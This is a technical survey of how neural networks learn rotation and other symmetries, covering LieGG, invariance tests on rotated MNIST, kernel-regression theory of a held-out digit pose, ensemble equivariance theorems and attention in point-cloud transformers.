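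The method depends on using the same h for every input. Karjol, Laxmi and AP (2026), in *Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery*, use the same equation and extend it to symmetries whose direction varies from place to place. They point out that a single output number then rules out only one direction at each point. For a 784-pixel image, 783 independent directions of change would leave the output unchanged to first order, and nearly all of them would be meaningless.

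### A function of the radius

Suppose F(x, y) = x² + y², the squared distance from the origin, whose gradient is (2x, 2y). For a matrix h with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the equation becomes

2(ax² + (b + c)xy + dy²) = 0.

The point (1, 0) forces a = 0, and the point (0, 1) forces d = 0. Any point off the axes then forces c = −b. The only solutions are multiples of the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which generates rotations. The multiple is undetermined because rotating twice as fast traces the same circles.

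With many points spread evenly around the unit circle, the decomposition gives four directions. The table's last column is the squared singular value divided by the number of points, which is the mean squared rate at which F changes.

| Rows of h, before scaling to length 1 | Effect on the plane | Mean squared change in F |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | Enlarges everything | 2 |
| (1, 0), (0, −1) | Stretches one axis and squeezes the other | 1 |
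| (0, 1), (1, 0) | Does the same along the diagonals | 1 |
| (0, −1), (1, 0) | Rotates | 0 |

Requiring h to be a matrix makes the answer more definite. Shaw, Kunapuli and colleagues (2025) note in *Lie Group Symmetry Discovery and Enforcement Using Vector Fields* that a vector field that leaves F unchanged still does so when multiplied by any function. For example, points far from the centre could circle faster than points near it, and F would stay constant even though this swirl is not a rotation. No matrix produces such a swirl, so the requirement excludes it.

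### The version for images

For an MNIST image, a matrix acting on the pixel values would have 784² = 614,656 entries, far too many to interpret. Moskalev and colleagues instead let a 2-by-2 matrix act on the pixel positions. If I(p) is the brightness at position p, measured from the centre of the image, the equation becomes

Σₚ (∂F/∂I(p)) ∇I(p)ᵀ h p = 0.

Each term multiplies the network's response to one pixel by the change in brightness at that pixel as h moves the image. Only four unknowns remain, so each image contributes a row of four numbers. The brightness gradient is ill-defined because brightness jumps from one pixel to the next, so the images are first blurred slightly.

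Because the image version is restricted to 2-by-2 matrices, which keep the centre fixed, it can find rotation, scaling, stretching and their mixtures, but not shifts or changes in stroke thickness. Like the Lie-derivative measure, it cannot detect invariance that holds only for quarter turns. *Explicit Discovery of Nonlinear Symmetries from Dynamic Data* (2025) presents a later method that also starts from a trained network, but allows generators with nonlinear terms and determines how many generators there are.

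LieGG has two further weaknesses when the network is a classifier. The theorem behind it concerns a function that is zero exactly on the data, which a digit classifier with some errors only approximates. The code printed in the paper also differentiates the sum of the network's outputs, so it would miss the effect of a transformation that raised one of the ten class scores and lowered another by the same amount.

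### Symmetry variance and symmetry bias

Moskalev and colleagues derive two numbers from the decomposition, the symmetry variance and the symmetry bias. The symmetry variance is the smallest squared singular value divided by the number of images. It is the mean squared rate at which the output changes along the direction that affects it least, and it can be computed without knowing the true symmetry. The symmetry bias is the distance between a recovered matrix and the nearest generator of the true group, so that group must be known. For a 2-by-2 matrix of length 1, the bias is 0 for a pure rotation and 1 for a pure scaling or stretch.

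Even a small bias matters over a large angle. Suppose the recovered generator is the rotation generator plus 0.05 times the identity, which gives a bias of about 0.05. Each full turn then also enlarges the digit by a factor of exp(0.05 × 2π) ≈ 1.37, so its points move along spirals. If the error is a stretch instead of a scaling, the digit shears as it turns.

They first checked the method on a formula that takes two five-dimensional vectors and gives the same value when both rotate together. Rotations in five dimensions have ten independent generators. After training an ordinary network on this formula, they found singular values close to zero, and the matching directions were almost exactly those of the rotation group. The directions were accurate even with a small training set, but more training data reduced the symmetry variance. They also applied LieGG to an untrained network with the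 symmetry built in, and both numbers were zero, as expected.

### What the digit classifiers had learned

For digits, Moskalev and colleagues used the mnist-rot benchmark and two perceptrons, plain networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. One had two layers and about 40,000 parameters, and the other had six layers and about 160,000. LieGG recovered a generator close to rotation from both. The two-layer network's generator had a higher bias, and applying it to a digit resized and sheared the digit as well as rotating it.

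The singular values did not fall to zero as quickly as they had for the formula, so the networks had learned approximately the right transformation without becoming fully invariant to it. This may be partly because rotations on a pixel grid are only approximate. As with the other measures, a low bias is evidence of learning only if an untrained perceptron has a higher bias.

The two networks differ in both depth and size, so this comparison can't separate the effects of each. Moskalev and colleagues therefore trained networks with 40,000 to 200,000 parameters and one to five hidden layers. Networks with more parameters had lower symmetry variance, and those with few parameters had higher bias. Given enough parameters, deep networks were more invariant than wide ones with the same number. Depth improved the bias less consistently, and the bias fluctuated beyond three hidden layers. Networks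 that balanced width and depth had the lowest bias.

More accurate networks tended to have learned the symmetry better, but the relationship was loose. Test accuracy had a correlation of −0.49 with symmetry variance and −0.31 with symmetry bias, so linear fits would explain roughly a quarter and a tenth of the variation in accuracy, respectively. Some equally accurate networks differed in how well they had learned the symmetry. The correlations pool networks of different sizes, and size could affect both accuracy and how well a network learns the symmetry.

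They also looked inside a seven-layer perceptron. In one version, they trained the first three layers separately as a small classifier, put them back and continued training. This made the symmetry in the middle layers more precise and those layers more invariant. But the last two layers ended up with nearly the same values whatever the training procedure, so a measurement at the output can hide differences in how earlier layers treat rotation.

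### Invariance away from the training data

LieGG computes its equations on images like those the network trained on. In a follow-up, *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) examined whether learned invariance holds on other kinds of images. They trained five-layer perceptrons in three ways on MNIST digits in the four quarter-turn orientations. All three networks used augmentation. One also had invariance built in by sharing weights across the four orientations. Another was also penalized for differences between its logits, the class scores before conversion to probabilities, for an image and its turned copy.

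They compared the logits directly. They also compared saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a decision, after rotating the maps back to a common orientation. A similarity of 1 between maps meant that the network relied on the same parts of the digit each time.

| Training | Accuracy | Logit error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
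| Augmentation and shared weights | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The network with augmentation alone was almost as accurate as the one with shared weights, but it relied on different pixels in different orientations. In a two-dimensional map of its last hidden layer, the four orientations of one digit could lie far apart while staying within the region of the correct class. The logit error is hard to judge because it grows with the size of the logits. The saliency maps can change considerably after small changes because they keep only pixels close to the maximum, but the similarity of 0.17 between this network's maps is still far below that of the other two networks.

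Moskalev and colleagues then gradually blended the digits with images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The invariance of the network trained with augmentation alone deteriorated quickly, even with a slight blend. The other two networks kept a low invariance error under much stronger blending. The invariance learned through augmentation alone was thus largely tied to the digits. The networks were small perceptrons, and Moskalev and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to other kinds of network.

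The penalty made the networks invariant, but it also made them less sensitive to changes of any kind, which may explain why their accuracy fell by six percentage points. For a network consisting of a single matrix W, reducing the logit error provably can't increase the largest factor by which W amplifies an input. A network that barely responds to anything will also have a low symmetry variance in LieGG, so interpreting a low value requires comparing the smallest singular value with the others.

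### A statistical test of two LeNets

LieGG doesn't indicate how large a departure from invariance could arise by chance. The randomization test that Chiu and colleagues applied to their two LeNets does, but the experimenter has to specify the group. Its null hypothesis is that, for a given original digit, a random rotation does not change the distribution of the predicted probabilities. The test first computes a statistic T from the network's outputs for 100 images. It then turns every image by its own random angle, runs the network again and recomputes T, and repeats this B times. The p-value is

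p = (1 + number of repetitions with T at least as large as the original) / (1 + B).

Under the null hypothesis, the original T is another draw from the same distribution, so it should rarely be among the largest. With B = 100, the test rejects at the 5% level if at most four repetitions reach the original value.

Chiu and colleagues measure invariance by the rejection rate over many samples, which settled near 5% only for the LeNet trained on rotated images. They warn against relying on single tests during training. Testing a perfectly invariant network at twenty checkpoints should produce about one rejection.

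The result is harder to interpret because Chiu and colleagues drew the starting images from a test set of digits that were already rotated. If those rotations were uniform over the full circle, another random rotation would not change the distribution of outputs for any network, however poorly it handled rotation. Rejections could then come only from side effects, such as the blur from interpolating the image a second time. The two networks did behave differently, so the procedure was sensitive to something about their training. But a 5% rejection rate would be stronger evidence of invariance if the test had started from upright digits.

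Repeating the test without the 9s removes the conflict between rotation and the labels of 6 and 9. A network that has learned upright digits well should change its answer when a 6 is turned upside down, and the test counts that change as a lack of invariance. A network trained on digits at every angle can instead split its probability between 6 and 9 when the digit is ambiguous, which keeps its output invariant but makes it less accurate. This is consistent with the augmented LeNet's rate, which stayed about the same without the 9s. Moskalev and colleagues left out the 9s in their 2023 experiments for the same reason.

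### Symmetry of the data and symmetry of the model

Shaw and colleagues define a symmetry relative to a chosen function. Symmetries of the images' probability density belong to the data, while symmetries of a classifier's output belong to the model. The two can differ completely, as when one network learns to classify rotated digits and another learns to predict their angle from the same images. The data have the same rotational symmetry in both cases, but the second network's output has to change whenever a digit is rotated.

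LieGAN searches for symmetries of the data without needing a classifier. According to *Learning Equivariant Functions via Quadratic Forms* (2025), it learns generators while a second network tries to distinguish transformed samples from real ones. *LieAugmenter* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and Jegelka, 2025) instead trains the generators together with a classifier, using the generators to make transformed copies of each training image. If a transformation changes the digit's identity, the classification loss rises and training moves the generators away from that transformation. Further penalties keep the generators simple and prevent them from leaving the images unchanged.

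These methods were tested on rotated MNIST in two ways. In the first, both training and test digits were rotated by any angle. In the second, the training digits were within 90 degrees of upright and the test digits were at the remaining angles. The table gives averages over three runs. The known-rotation row is for a network trained with the correct augmentation. Augerino+ is an earlier method that learns its augmentations from the classification task.

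| Training | Accuracy, all angles | Accuracy, unseen half | Equivariance error, all angles | Equivariance error, unseen half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 96.17% | 55.24% | 5.52 | 7.19 |
| Known rotation | 99.06% | 99.09% | 4.01 | 3.87 |
| Augerino+ | 96.85% | 57.68% | 5.09 | 3.97 |
| LieGAN's generators | 98.69% | 91.59% | 5.04 | 5.82 |
| LieAugmenter | 99.08% | 90.82% | 3.10 | 3.26 |

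With all angles in the training set, LieGAN recovered the rotation generator almost perfectly, but the network trained on those images without further augmentation had a clearly higher equivariance error than LieAugmenter's network. Finding the symmetry in the images therefore did not show how equivariant a classifier trained on them would be. With only half the angles, the training images no longer had the full symmetry, although a digit's label still did not depend on its angle. LieGAN's generator became less accurate and differed between runs, while LieAugmenter's stayed close to the rotation generator.

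Santos-Escriche and colleagues' claim that LieAugmenter matches training with the known rotation in this harder setting holds for equivariance error but not for accuracy. LieAugmenter's accuracy was about eight points lower and varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.49 points. Augerino+ had nearly the same equivariance error as the known rotation but only 58% accuracy, so a low equivariance error doesn't guarantee correct labels. Because LieAugmenter also trains its classifier to respect the generators it finds, its success isn't evidence that ordinary training would produce the same symmetry.

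A comparison network with quarter-turn symmetry built into its architecture reached only 55.60% on the unseen half of the angles. A half turn maps every angle in that half to one in the training range, so a network whose output was invariant to quarter turns should have done about as well there as on the training angles. The shortfall suggests that symmetry needs testing even when it is built into the architecture.

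A model's symmetry is also poor evidence about the data. The untrained network in LieGG's first experiment was already invariant. Conversely, Santos-Escriche and colleagues object that methods like LieGG can find a symmetry of the data only if the network had to learn it to perform well. A network with many more parameters than it needs may perform well without learning the symmetry.

Methods of both kinds can also return a generator when no symmetry exists. Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested this with a regression task whose target was a fixed random network, which has no continuous symmetry. LieGAN and Augerino+ produced dense, noisy matrices. LieAugmenter produced matrices with a single large entry, but the entry's position changed from run to run, which showed that there was no consistent symmetry.

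## Leaving out one pose of one digit

In the harder test of LieAugmenter, every digit lacked the same half of the angles, so the training images contained no complete orbit. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Perin and Deny removed only the upright pose of one digit class and kept the other nine classes at every angle. If the network learns from those nine classes that rotating a digit does not change its label, and applies this rule to the tenth, it should recognise that digit upright too.

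### The experiment

Perin and Deny's dataset contains MNIST digits at N evenly spaced angles. They held out all upright images of one digit, such as the 5, and randomly split the remaining images into 90% for training and 10% for an ordinary test. They repeated the experiment for each of the other digits. The network still trains on most of the other rotations of the same handwritten 5s, so unfamiliar handwriting can't explain a failure on the upright ones.

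The experiment tested three small networks: a perceptron with hidden layers of 512 and 128 units, a convolutional network with two convolutional layers, and a two-layer vision transformer with patches of 4 by 4 pixels. Each was trained for 20 passes through the data.

With eight angles, all three networks did about as well on the ordinary test images as on the training images, but considerably worse on the held-out pose. Perin and Deny plot these accuracies without giving numbers. Training for more than 1,000 passes did not help, so the networks showed no sign of grokking, a sudden improvement on test data long after the training accuracy has levelled off. When Perin and Deny varied the number of angles, N, from 2 to 64, accuracy on the held-out pose rose with N for all three networks until they classified it successfully.

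The test is unfair for two of the ten classes, the 6 and the 9. Every N in the experiment is even, so the training set always contains upside-down 9s with the label 9. When the 6 is the incomplete class, even a network that handled rotation perfectly could classify an upright 6 as a 9, because the two look alike. The average over all ten classes therefore somewhat understates how well the networks handle rotation.

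The training set contains no upright 5s, so a network can also reduce its training loss by learning that upright images are never 5s. This rule fits the training data as well as rotation invariance does, and the experiment shows which of the two the network's behaviour is closer to.

### Wide networks as kernel regression

Perin and Deny explain the results with a theory of very wide networks, which starts from kernel regression. A kernel k(x, x′) is a number for how similar two images are, and the Gram matrix K lists this number for every pair of images. Kernel regression predicts the label of an image x from its similarities to the training images,

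f(x) = c₁k(x, x₁) + c₂k(x, x₂) + …,

where the coefficients c make f return the correct label for every training image.

A neural network has its own kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). A gradient descent step that improves the output for one image x′ changes the weights, which also changes the output for any other image x. The NTK measures how strongly the two outputs are coupled. It is the dot product of their gradients with respect to the weights.

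In an ordinary network, the NTK changes during training. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that it stays fixed if the layers are infinitely wide, because each weight then barely moves. If such a network is trained to convergence with a squared-error loss, its prediction, averaged over random starting weights, equals that of kernel regression with the NTK. The labels and the table of similarities then determine whether the network classifies the missing pose correctly.

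### A formula for the missing pose

Suppose a dataset contains one image of class A and one of class B, each with all its N rotations, and the A images are labeled +1 and the B images −1. Rotation preserves dot products, so the dot product of A turned by i steps and A turned by j steps depends only on j − i. For a perceptron and images of equal length, the NTK depends only on the dot product. The Gram matrix within one orbit is therefore circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moving to the front.

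Now list the 2N images alternately, as A₀, B₀, A₁, B₁ and so on, and suppose that the whole Gram matrix is circulant in this order. This requires the two orbits to be equally spaced and each image to be equally similar to its two neighbours from the other class. If one image is missing from training, the error of kernel regression on it is

ε = λ_N⁻¹ / ⟨λ⁻¹⟩.

The numbers λ are the eigenvalues of K, and the angle brackets denote the average over all 2N eigenvalues. K is circulant, so its eigenvectors are waves around the circle of images. The slowest wave is constant. The fastest, with eigenvalue λ_N, alternates between +1 and −1 as the labels do. For a missing image with the label +1, the prediction is 1 − ε, so it has the wrong sign when ε is greater than 1.

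The proof is short. Let u be the full list of correct labels, and let e be the list with a 1 at the missing image and 0 elsewhere. Kernel regression fills the gap so that y = u − εe makes yᵀK⁻¹y as small as possible. Written out, this quantity is

yᵀK⁻¹y = uᵀK⁻¹u − 2ε eᵀK⁻¹u + ε² eᵀK⁻¹e,

and it is smallest at

ε = eᵀK⁻¹u / eᵀK⁻¹e.

Since u is the fastest wave, K⁻¹u = u/λ_N, and the numerator is 1/λ_N. The denominator is a diagonal entry of K⁻¹. Because K⁻¹ is also circulant, its diagonal entries all equal the average of the inverse eigenvalues of K.

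Perin and Deny also extend the formula to any finite group, including groups in which the order of two transformations matters.

### A worked example with four images

The smallest case has two poses, upright and upside down. The four images are A₀, B₀, A₁ and B₁, and the upright A₀ is missing from training. Each image has similarity 1 to itself, a to the two images of the other class, and b to the other image of its own class. The first row of K is (1, a, b, a), and its eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and λ_N = 1 − 2a + b.

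| | a = 0.6, b = 0.3 | a = 0.2, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 2.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 1.9, 0.5, 0.5, 1.1 |
| λ_N⁻¹ | 10 | 0.91 |
| ⟨λ⁻¹⟩ | 3.31 | 1.36 |
| Error ε | 3.02 | 0.67 |
| Prediction for A₀ (correct: +1) | −2.02 | 0.33 |
| Prediction if B₁ is missing as well | −0.75 | 0.38 |

In the first case, the missing image resembles the other class more than its own upside-down copy, and kernel regression misclassifies it. In the second case, it resembles its own copy more, and the prediction has the correct sign. If a is 0.6, b must exceed about 0.67 for the prediction to be correct.

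The last row of the table shows whether the complete class helps. B₀ and B₁ together show that a half turn leaves the label of B unchanged. A method that learned this rule and applied it to A would do better with B₁ in the training set. In both cases, kernel regression does worse with B₁, because B₁ is just one more image with the label −1.

### Why more angles help

Perin and Deny first studied the formula on an artificial dataset. They placed the two classes on two parallel rings in three-dimensional space, with one ring turned by half a step so that its points fell between those of the other. They used a Gaussian kernel, so similarity fell off smoothly with distance. Moving the rings apart reduced the error by raising λ_N. Adding points to each ring also reduced the error, but by raising ⟨λ⁻¹⟩. When neighbouring points are very similar, patterns that vary quickly along a ring have tiny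 eigenvalues, whose inverses make this average large.

For example, suppose two rings of radius 1 are about 1.52 apart, and two points at distance d have similarity exp(−d²). The formula gives an error of 1.01 with two points per ring, 0.82 with four and 0.17 with eight. Almost all of this improvement comes from the missing point's own ring. With eight points per ring, deleting the other ring only lowers the error from 0.17 to 0.15.

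A network that succeeds with many angles is thus interpolating between neighbouring images. At N = 8, the nearest training copies of an upright 5 are 45 degrees away in either direction. At N = 64, they are less than 6 degrees away and look almost the same as the missing image. Variation in handwriting narrows the gap further, since a 5 written with a 6-degree lean looks upright when turned about 6 degrees the other way. A classifier that only compares images with their neighbours could therefore succeed at N = 64 without using the fact that the other nine digits keep their labels when rotated.

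A better test of whether a network uses the group would leave out a whole arc of the 5's orbit, so that adding more angles could not bring training images closer to the middle of the gap. Perin and Deny derive the equations for several missing poses, which form a system rather than a single ratio, but they do not pursue this case.

Perin and Deny argue that this result is compatible with the view that neural networks prefer simple solutions, even though a rule that ignores rotation would be simple. They say that studies of this preference usually define simplicity as smoothness, meaning that similar inputs get similar outputs. Rotated copies of a digit can be far apart in pixel space. An upside-down 4, they suggest, may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4, so a preference for smooth functions gives no reason to expect a network to group the two 4s together.

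### From rings to digits

Real digits do not meet the formula's conditions. The orbits of two MNIST digits are generally not equally spaced, so a 3 need not lie midway between two rotations of a 7. Perin and Deny therefore made the Gram matrix circulant by replacing each entry with the average along its (wrapped-around) diagonal. They had no prior justification for this step, which they call circularization, and relied on experiments to check it. They also scaled all images to the same length. Because the two classes are interchangeable in the circularized matrix, they compared the formula with the average of two exact errors, one with an image of class A missing and one with an image of class B missing.

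For pairs of digits in eight poses each, the formula closely matched the exact error of infinitely wide perceptrons with one or five hidden layers and, less closely, the error of a normally trained perceptron of ordinary width. The last comparison matters most for the original experiment, because infinite width is the theory's other main assumption.

For perceptrons, the two parts of the formula also corresponded to simple properties of the images. λ_N rose roughly in proportion to the distance between the centres of the two orbits. ⟨λ⁻¹⟩ rose with the inverse of the orbit's radius, which is the distance from each rotated image to the orbit's centre. The orbit of a perfectly round "o" has a radius of zero because rotation never changes the image, so the missing pose is already in the training set. The orbit of an image with a single bright pixel away from the centre has a large radius because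 the rotated copies do not overlap.

The full experiment has ten classes and many images of each, so Perin and Deny needed further approximations. For two classes with 13 original digits each, they averaged the formula over all pairs of orbits. The average no longer gave the correct size of the error, but it still indicated which datasets had larger errors. For ten classes, they counted a missing image as correct if the formula gave the correct class when compared with each of the other nine. As the number of angles grew, this predicted accuracy rose much like a trained perceptron's. Neither curve had the sudden jump one might expect if the network began to use the symmetry at some point.

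### Convolutional networks and the limits of the theory

The approximation works less well for a convolutional network that ends in global average pooling, which averages each feature map over all positions. On pairs of digits in eight poses, this network's exact errors were very low, though not zero. The formula's errors were also low but matched the exact ones less closely, and its two parts no longer corresponded to distances between images. Perin and Deny suspect that circularization changes this network's Gram matrix too drastically.

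This case also complicates their broader conclusion that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that are not built in. The pooled network has no built-in invariance to rotation, yet it performed well on the missing pose. They speculate that it recognises small pieces of stroke that the rotated copies share. A version with non-overlapping filters failed on some pairs, which is consistent with this explanation. The success may therefore come from how the architecture measures similarity, as the theory suggests, and not from anything the network learned about rotation from the complete class.

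Sideways shifts give a cleaner comparison, because global average pooling makes a convolutional network exactly invariant to shifts that wrap around the image. All shifted copies of a digit then have the same similarity to one another, so some eigenvalues of the Gram matrix become zero and ⟨λ⁻¹⟩ becomes infinite. The formula therefore gives an error of zero, and the experiment matched this to numerical precision. A convolutional network without the pooling did not generalise well to the missing shift. Its convolutional layers are equivariant to shifts, but the layers after them also have to preserve the symmetry.

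Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, reports a similar contrast for rotations with a larger gap in the data. Wang trained small networks to predict how three-dimensional point clouds change over time, using only a limited range of orientations. A network with rotation equivariance built into its architecture had the same error at all orientations. An ordinary network's error was 17.2 times as large at the worst unseen orientation as in the training range. Built-in equivariance guarantees only that the error is uniform, and the equivariant network's error was a moderate 0.43 on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

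The theory's main limitation is that it treats the kernel as fixed. In networks of ordinary width, the kernel can change quickly in the first few passes through the data and become better suited to the task. Perin and Deny acknowledge that networks which learn features this way might learn a symmetry and generalise it, at least in some cases. Their perceptron, convolutional network and transformer all had ordinary width and still failed, so the failure at eight angles doesn't depend on the theory. But they trained small networks on a single dataset with standard settings. Small transformers can extrapolate to larger transformations in other tasks, and whether large pretrained models recognise objects in unusual poses is a separate empirical question.

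### Ensembles trained on every rotation

Two other theoretical results, both about ensembles, seem at first to suggest the opposite. An ensemble averages the predictions of many networks trained from different random starting weights. In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved that an ensemble of infinitely wide networks is exactly equivariant if the training set contains every rotation of every image. This holds throughout training and for every input, even those unlike any in the training set. The individual networks are not equivariant, and their architecture need not have any built-in symmetry.

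For a perceptron classifier, the proof uses the same kernel as before. The ensemble's prediction for an image x is

f̄(x) = Θ(x, X) M y,

where Θ(x, X) lists the NTK between x and each training image, y lists the labels, and the matrix M depends on the Gram matrix and the training time. Turning both images by g leaves their similarity unchanged, so comparing gx with the training set is the same as comparing x with the training set turned back by g. Because the training set contains all rotations, turning it back only puts the same images in a different order. The images that swap places have the same label, and M treats them alike. The sum therefore doesn't change, and f̄(gx) = f̄(x).

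The theorem does not imply that the ensemble is accurate. Before training, the average prediction is zero for every image, which is invariant but useless. Equivariance is also only approximate in practice, because ensembles and network widths are finite and no training set can contain every angle of a continuous rotation. Gerken and Kessel derived bounds on the resulting errors. In experiments on a physical lattice model, Fashion-MNIST and images of tissue slices, they found that even small ensembles were close to equivariant.

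Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, showed that ensembles can learn equivariance without infinitely wide networks. Their proof works with the weights instead of the kernel. Feeding a rotated image to a network gives the same result as feeding the original image to a network with correspondingly transformed weights and then transforming the output. If a set of starting weights and its transformed version are equally likely, and the training data favor neither, they remain equally likely throughout training. Individual networks can deviate from equivariance, but the deviations cancel when the ensemble's outputs are averaged. The proof covers continuous rotations and training on randomly rotated batches.

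The theorem applies only if transforming the weights gives a network that the architecture allows. A convolutional filter whose non-zero entries form a symmetrical pattern meets this condition for quarter turns. Nordenfors and Flinth also give a lopsided pattern that does not meet it, because a quarter turn moves some weights to places where the architecture requires zeros.

Both theorems concern the average of many networks, so neither conflicts with the earlier finding that a single perceptron trained on rotated digits loses its invariance as the images become more like clothing.

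They don't conflict with the missing-pose experiment either, because leaving out a pose breaks the condition on the data. If the training set contains every pose of the 5 except the upright one, some rotations turn a training image into the missing upright 5. Rotating the set then no longer just reorders it, so the step in Gerken and Kessel's proof that requires this fails. Nordenfors and Flinth likewise say that training on data without the full symmetry will most likely not produce an equivariant model.

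In the four-image example with a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, the fully trained ensemble predicts +1 for A in both poses when all four images are in the training set. When A₀ is left out of training, the ensemble still predicts +1 for A₁ but predicts −2.02 for A₀. Averaging more networks can't correct this, because Perin and Deny's formula already describes the average over random starting weights.

Leaving out the 5 completely would restore the condition. If the training set contained the other nine digits in all four quarter-turn poses and no 5s, an infinitely wide ensemble would give any 5 the same scores in all four poses, although the ensemble would have no way to label it correctly. Adding 5s in only three of the poses lets the ensemble learn the class, but invariance is no longer guaranteed.

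## Small transformers trained on rotated point clouds

The vision transformer that failed on the missing pose received each digit as patches of pixels, but a transformer can also receive an object as a point cloud, a list of points in space. Rotating the object multiplies every point by the same 3-by-3 matrix, which is exact at any angle and avoids the blur and empty corners that rotating an image can produce. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses point clouds to study which symmetries a transformer learns from a limited number of transformed copies, and by what mechanism.

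### The network, the data and the error

The network has about 51,000 parameters. It turns the three coordinates of each point into a token of 64 numbers and passes the tokens through two blocks. In each block, a single-head attention step combines information across the points, and a small perceptron then processes each token separately. Both steps begin with LayerNorm, which rescales each token, and both add their result to the token they started from (a residual connection). The network then sums over the points and outputs class probabilities. It has no positional encoding, which most transformers use to mark where a token sits in a sentence or image, so the order of the points doesn't affect the output.

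The 3D Topology dataset contains five shapes: a sphere, a torus, a double torus, two separate spheres and two linked tori. Stretching or shearing a shape doesn't change its number of holes or pieces, or whether its parts are linked, so the labels stay correct under every transformation in the study. ModelNet10 contains ten kinds of object, such as chairs and tables, and each object has 1,024 points. For each training object, Santos-Escriche and colleagues drew a fixed number of random transformations by exponentiating combinations of the group's generators.

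They measured invariance by comparing the predicted probabilities Ψ(x) for an original object with those for its transformed copies:

error = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σⱼ KL(Ψ(xᵢ) ‖ Ψ(gⱼxᵢ)),

averaged over N objects and K transformations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p log(p/q) over the classes, and it is zero only if the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose a network with two classes gives an upright chair probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the turned chair 0.6 and 0.4. The predicted label is the same, but the error is 0.23.

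As with the earlier measures, a low error doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) similarly warns that accuracy can fall by 20 points at 120 degrees even when the drift in internal representations hardly grows with the rotation angle. Santos-Escriche and colleagues tried three other measures of invariance, including the squared distance between logits, and reached the same conclusions. The measures agreed least for shifts.

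### Which symmetries come easily

The study covers nine groups. The table combines the results from the two datasets. Santos-Escriche and colleagues plot the accuracies but don't give the numbers.

| Transformations | Groups | Numbers that specify one transformation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts; uniform scaling | T(3); Scale(3) | 3; 1 | Best accuracy and lowest error on ModelNet10, with few copies |
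| Rotations, without or with reflections | SO(3); O(3) | 3; 3 | Also strong on ModelNet10, but with more copies |
| Rotations and shifts, without or with scaling | SE(3); Sim(3) | 6; 7 | Few copies suffice on 3D Topology; harder on ModelNet10 |
| Linear maps that distort angles, without or with shifts | SL(3), GL(3); Aff(3) | 8, 9; 12 | Many more copies on 3D Topology, and still lower accuracy |

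Groups that distort angles have more dimensions, so a given number of random copies covers them more sparsely. This can't be the whole explanation, because Sim(3) has seven dimensions and SL(3) has eight, yet the transformer learned only Sim(3) easily on 3D Topology. The size of the transformations could also matter. A rotation preserves distances, whereas a random linear map may stretch a shape a great deal, and there is no common scale for matching their strength.

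The lower accuracy for rotations than for shifts on ModelNet10 may partly reflect lost information rather than a symmetry that is harder to learn. The objects come in a roughly standard orientation, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues centred and scaled them to a common range before transforming them. Shifting or scaling an object therefore removes no clue to its class, but rotating it hides which way is up. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025), a transformer correctly classified 84.5% of the objects in the larger ModelNet40 set without augmentation, and 75.7% with augmentation in both training and testing.

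A third dataset, 3D Tetris, gave the same ordering. It has eight shapes of four points each, and Santos-Escriche and colleagues made 50 noisy copies of each shape. Two of the shapes are mirror images of each other, so a network invariant to reflections can't tell them apart and can reach at most 87.5% accuracy. Distorting the angles can also turn one Tetris shape into another, so 3D Topology is the fairer test for the last row of the table.

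### How attention can ignore a rotation

For tokens xᵢ and xⱼ, attention computes the score

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ B xⱼ / √d,

where B is a learned matrix and d is the length of a token. An operation called softmax converts the scores in row i to positive weights that add up to 1,

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ),

and point i receives the average of all the points' value vectors (a linear function of their tokens) with these weights.

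If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, each attention score is a multiple of the dot product of two tokens. Rotations and reflections preserve dot products, so they leave every attention weight unchanged. In principle, an invariant classifier needs only dot products, because every rotation- and reflection-invariant polynomial of the points depends only on them.

B can also take other forms, because adding a constant to all scores in a row multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. Only the differences within a row matter. A transformation R that replaces each x with Rx preserves all the weights exactly when

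xᵢᵀ (RᵀBR − B)(xⱼ − xₖ) = 0

for all points i, j and k.

A quarter turn moves the points p = (1, 1) and q = (2, 1) to (−1, 1) and (−1, 2), and a flip from top to bottom moves them to (1, −1) and (2, −1). The table shows the scores in p's row, first with p itself and then with q, ignoring the factor √d.

| Rows of B | Transformation | Scores before | Scores after | Weight on q before | Weight on q after |
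|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | Quarter turn | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (1, 0), (0, 0) | Quarter turn | 1, 2 | 1, 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1), (0, 0) | Flip | 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The identity matrix preserves the scores themselves. The second matrix uses only horizontal coordinates, and the quarter turn changes the weights. With the third matrix, the reflection lowers both scores in p's row by 2 and both scores in q's row by 4, so the weights stay the same. The last example needs a reflection because no rotation can change the scores for two different points in the plane without also changing the weights.

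The third matrix works only because p and q are at the same height. If they were at different heights, the same flip would generally change the weights. A network could therefore have a matrix that keeps attention invariant on its training objects but not on others.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained the full transformer on ModelNet10, with 16 rotated copies of each object, to see whether trained networks have invariant attention. In both blocks, the attention weights hardly changed as a test object turned. The weights became more stable with more rotated copies in training, so the stability comes at least partly from training.

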